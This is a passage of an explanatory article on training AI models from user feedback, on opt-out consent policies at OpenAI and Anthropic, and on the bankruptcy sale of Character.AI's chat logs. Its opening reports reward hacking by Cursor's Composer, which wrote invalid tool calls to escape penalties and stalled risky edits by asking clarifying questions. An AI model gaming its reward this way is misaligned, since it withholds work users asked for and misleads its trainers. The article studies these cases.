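Cursor's model Composer has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls, so the model avoided the penalty for failing a task if it wrote an invalid call. Training therefore made Composer more likely to write invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

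In the other, less obvious case, part of the reward depended on the code Composer wrote, so asking the user a question carried no risk of a penalty. Under the simplified Tab reward, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance is worth −0.05 on average, while doing nothing is worth 0. That restraint is useful in Tab, but Composer's users have asked for an edit. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking for clarification, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until the team noticed and changed the reward.

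Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and won't tolerate it. That is plausible for code, which often fails visibly when it is wrong, but less so when users can't see the fault. For example, an edit with a security flaw may stay in the code because nobody has noticed it. In the GPT-4o case, users in the A/B test liked the model that OpenAI later withdrew.

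A five-hour cycle also leaves little time for the kind of hands-on testing that had raised doubts about GPT-4o. Cursor relies on automated tests before each release and on monitoring afterwards. These can catch a measurable change, such as a fall in the number of edits, but a gradual change in tone would be harder to detect.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations and types of work. A company's programmers would then train their own model through ordinary use. The training data would better represent the people who use the model, although the most active programmers would still have the most influence.

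### Whose chats companies train on

Chat companies could use a signal similar to Composer's. In *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025) propose counting a user's next message against an answer if the user is trying to repair the answer, and in its favour if the message shows that they got what they wanted. They report no results. They also specify that the system should work "with user permission". At OpenAI and Anthropic, users give or withhold permission through a setting.

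OpenAI trains on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. OpenAI's *Does the "Improve the model for everyone" setting sync* explains that switching the setting off keeps new conversations out of training, but OpenAI makes no promise there about earlier ones. It also doesn't train on temporary chats, which users can choose before they start a conversation. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on customers' data from its business products or its API (the service that lets other companies build on its models), but organisations can choose to share it.

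Before it changed its policy in 2025, Anthropic used consumers' Claude chats for training only if they had switched the setting on, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). Under the new policy, it may use them unless the user switches the setting off, and it may still process some content from people who do. Anthropic (2025) told existing users that they had to choose by 8 October to keep using Claude. For those who allow training, it extended data retention from 30 days to five years, according to heise online's *Opt-out required*.

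Anthropic applied the new terms only to new or resumed chats and coding sessions, so a conversation begun under the old terms can come under the new ones if the user returns to it.

### How opting out changes the data

These rules affect whose conversations are in the training data as well as how many. Most workplace use through business accounts is excluded by default, even though a model trained on consumers' chats may also serve businesses. People who otherwise contribute can use temporary chats to keep out particular conversations, presumably including many of the most sensitive ones. People who opt out entirely may also want different things from those who don't.

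In an invented example, an assistant has 1,000 users, and those who often discuss private matters are more likely to opt out and to want a gentle tone.

| Users | Number | Opt out | Left in the data | Want a gentle tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often discuss private matters | 300 | 60% | 120 | 90% |
| Seldom do | 700 | 10% | 630 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | | 750 | |

Of all 1,000 users, 550 (55%) want a gentle tone, compared with 360 of the 750 (48%) left in the data. A developer who counted each remaining person once would set the default against the wishes of most users.

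Weighting the two groups by their real sizes, as in the earlier example of heavy users, would bring the figure back to 55%. But this assumes that people who opted out want the same things as people in the same group who stayed. The developer also has to know which group the absent users belong to, and reading their chats to find out could defeat the purpose of opting out. An optional survey would be a better source.

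Making training opt-in would leave developers with less data, probably from a less representative group of people. InVivoGPT's donors all gave explicit consent, for example, but hardly any of them were 65 or older. A developer that respects people's wishes about their data may therefore need another way to learn what the missing people want.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

A training setting covers what one company does under its current terms, but chat logs can outlast the company. Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. It had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a court filing by the US Trustee programme, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies. Smalley (2026) describes the filing in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential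 sale of Character.AI chats*.

Users had received conflicting assurances. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that state attorneys general quoted this sentence from the company's privacy policy in court: "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But the policy also allowed the company to transfer personal information if someone bought the business. The Justice Department's office called the policy ambiguous and pointed out that Character.AI had updated it on 1 July, when the company was already looking for a buyer. When users asked a chatbot on the service whether their conversations were private, it told them it wouldn't share anything without their permission.

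In mid-November, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm registered one day earlier. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) examined the signed contract, which required a court order allowing the chats to move without asking users for consent again. Character.AI gave the buyer several assurances about privacy and consent, but these would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer committed to no privacy rules after that.

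A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI's assets. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The chats included some with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. The attorneys general argued that nothing would oblige the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or delete data when users asked.

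The attorneys general also asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data and the models trained on it, as *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) explains. Character.AI has disclosed that it trains its models on users' interactions. Deleting a chat from the log doesn't undo its effect on a model, and people can sometimes recover personal details from a model trained on them. The attorneys general cited cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2022, for instance, the commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy any models built with information its Kurbo programme had collected from children under 13.

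Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the chats would move with the service so that people could keep using their accounts, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data would transfer. That meets part of the objection, but the AI models are part of the sale, and the company did not say whether it had trained them on minors' chats.

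Character.AI may be able to find out which of its models learned from a person's chats. Jones reports that the company told the proposed buyer it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. Any developer that wants to honour people's choices after training would need similar records. Without them, it couldn't tell which models had learned from a person's chats, even if it deleted the chats themselves.

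The bankruptcy court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December 2026. It could still attach conditions, such as asking adult users to agree before their chats move to the new owner.
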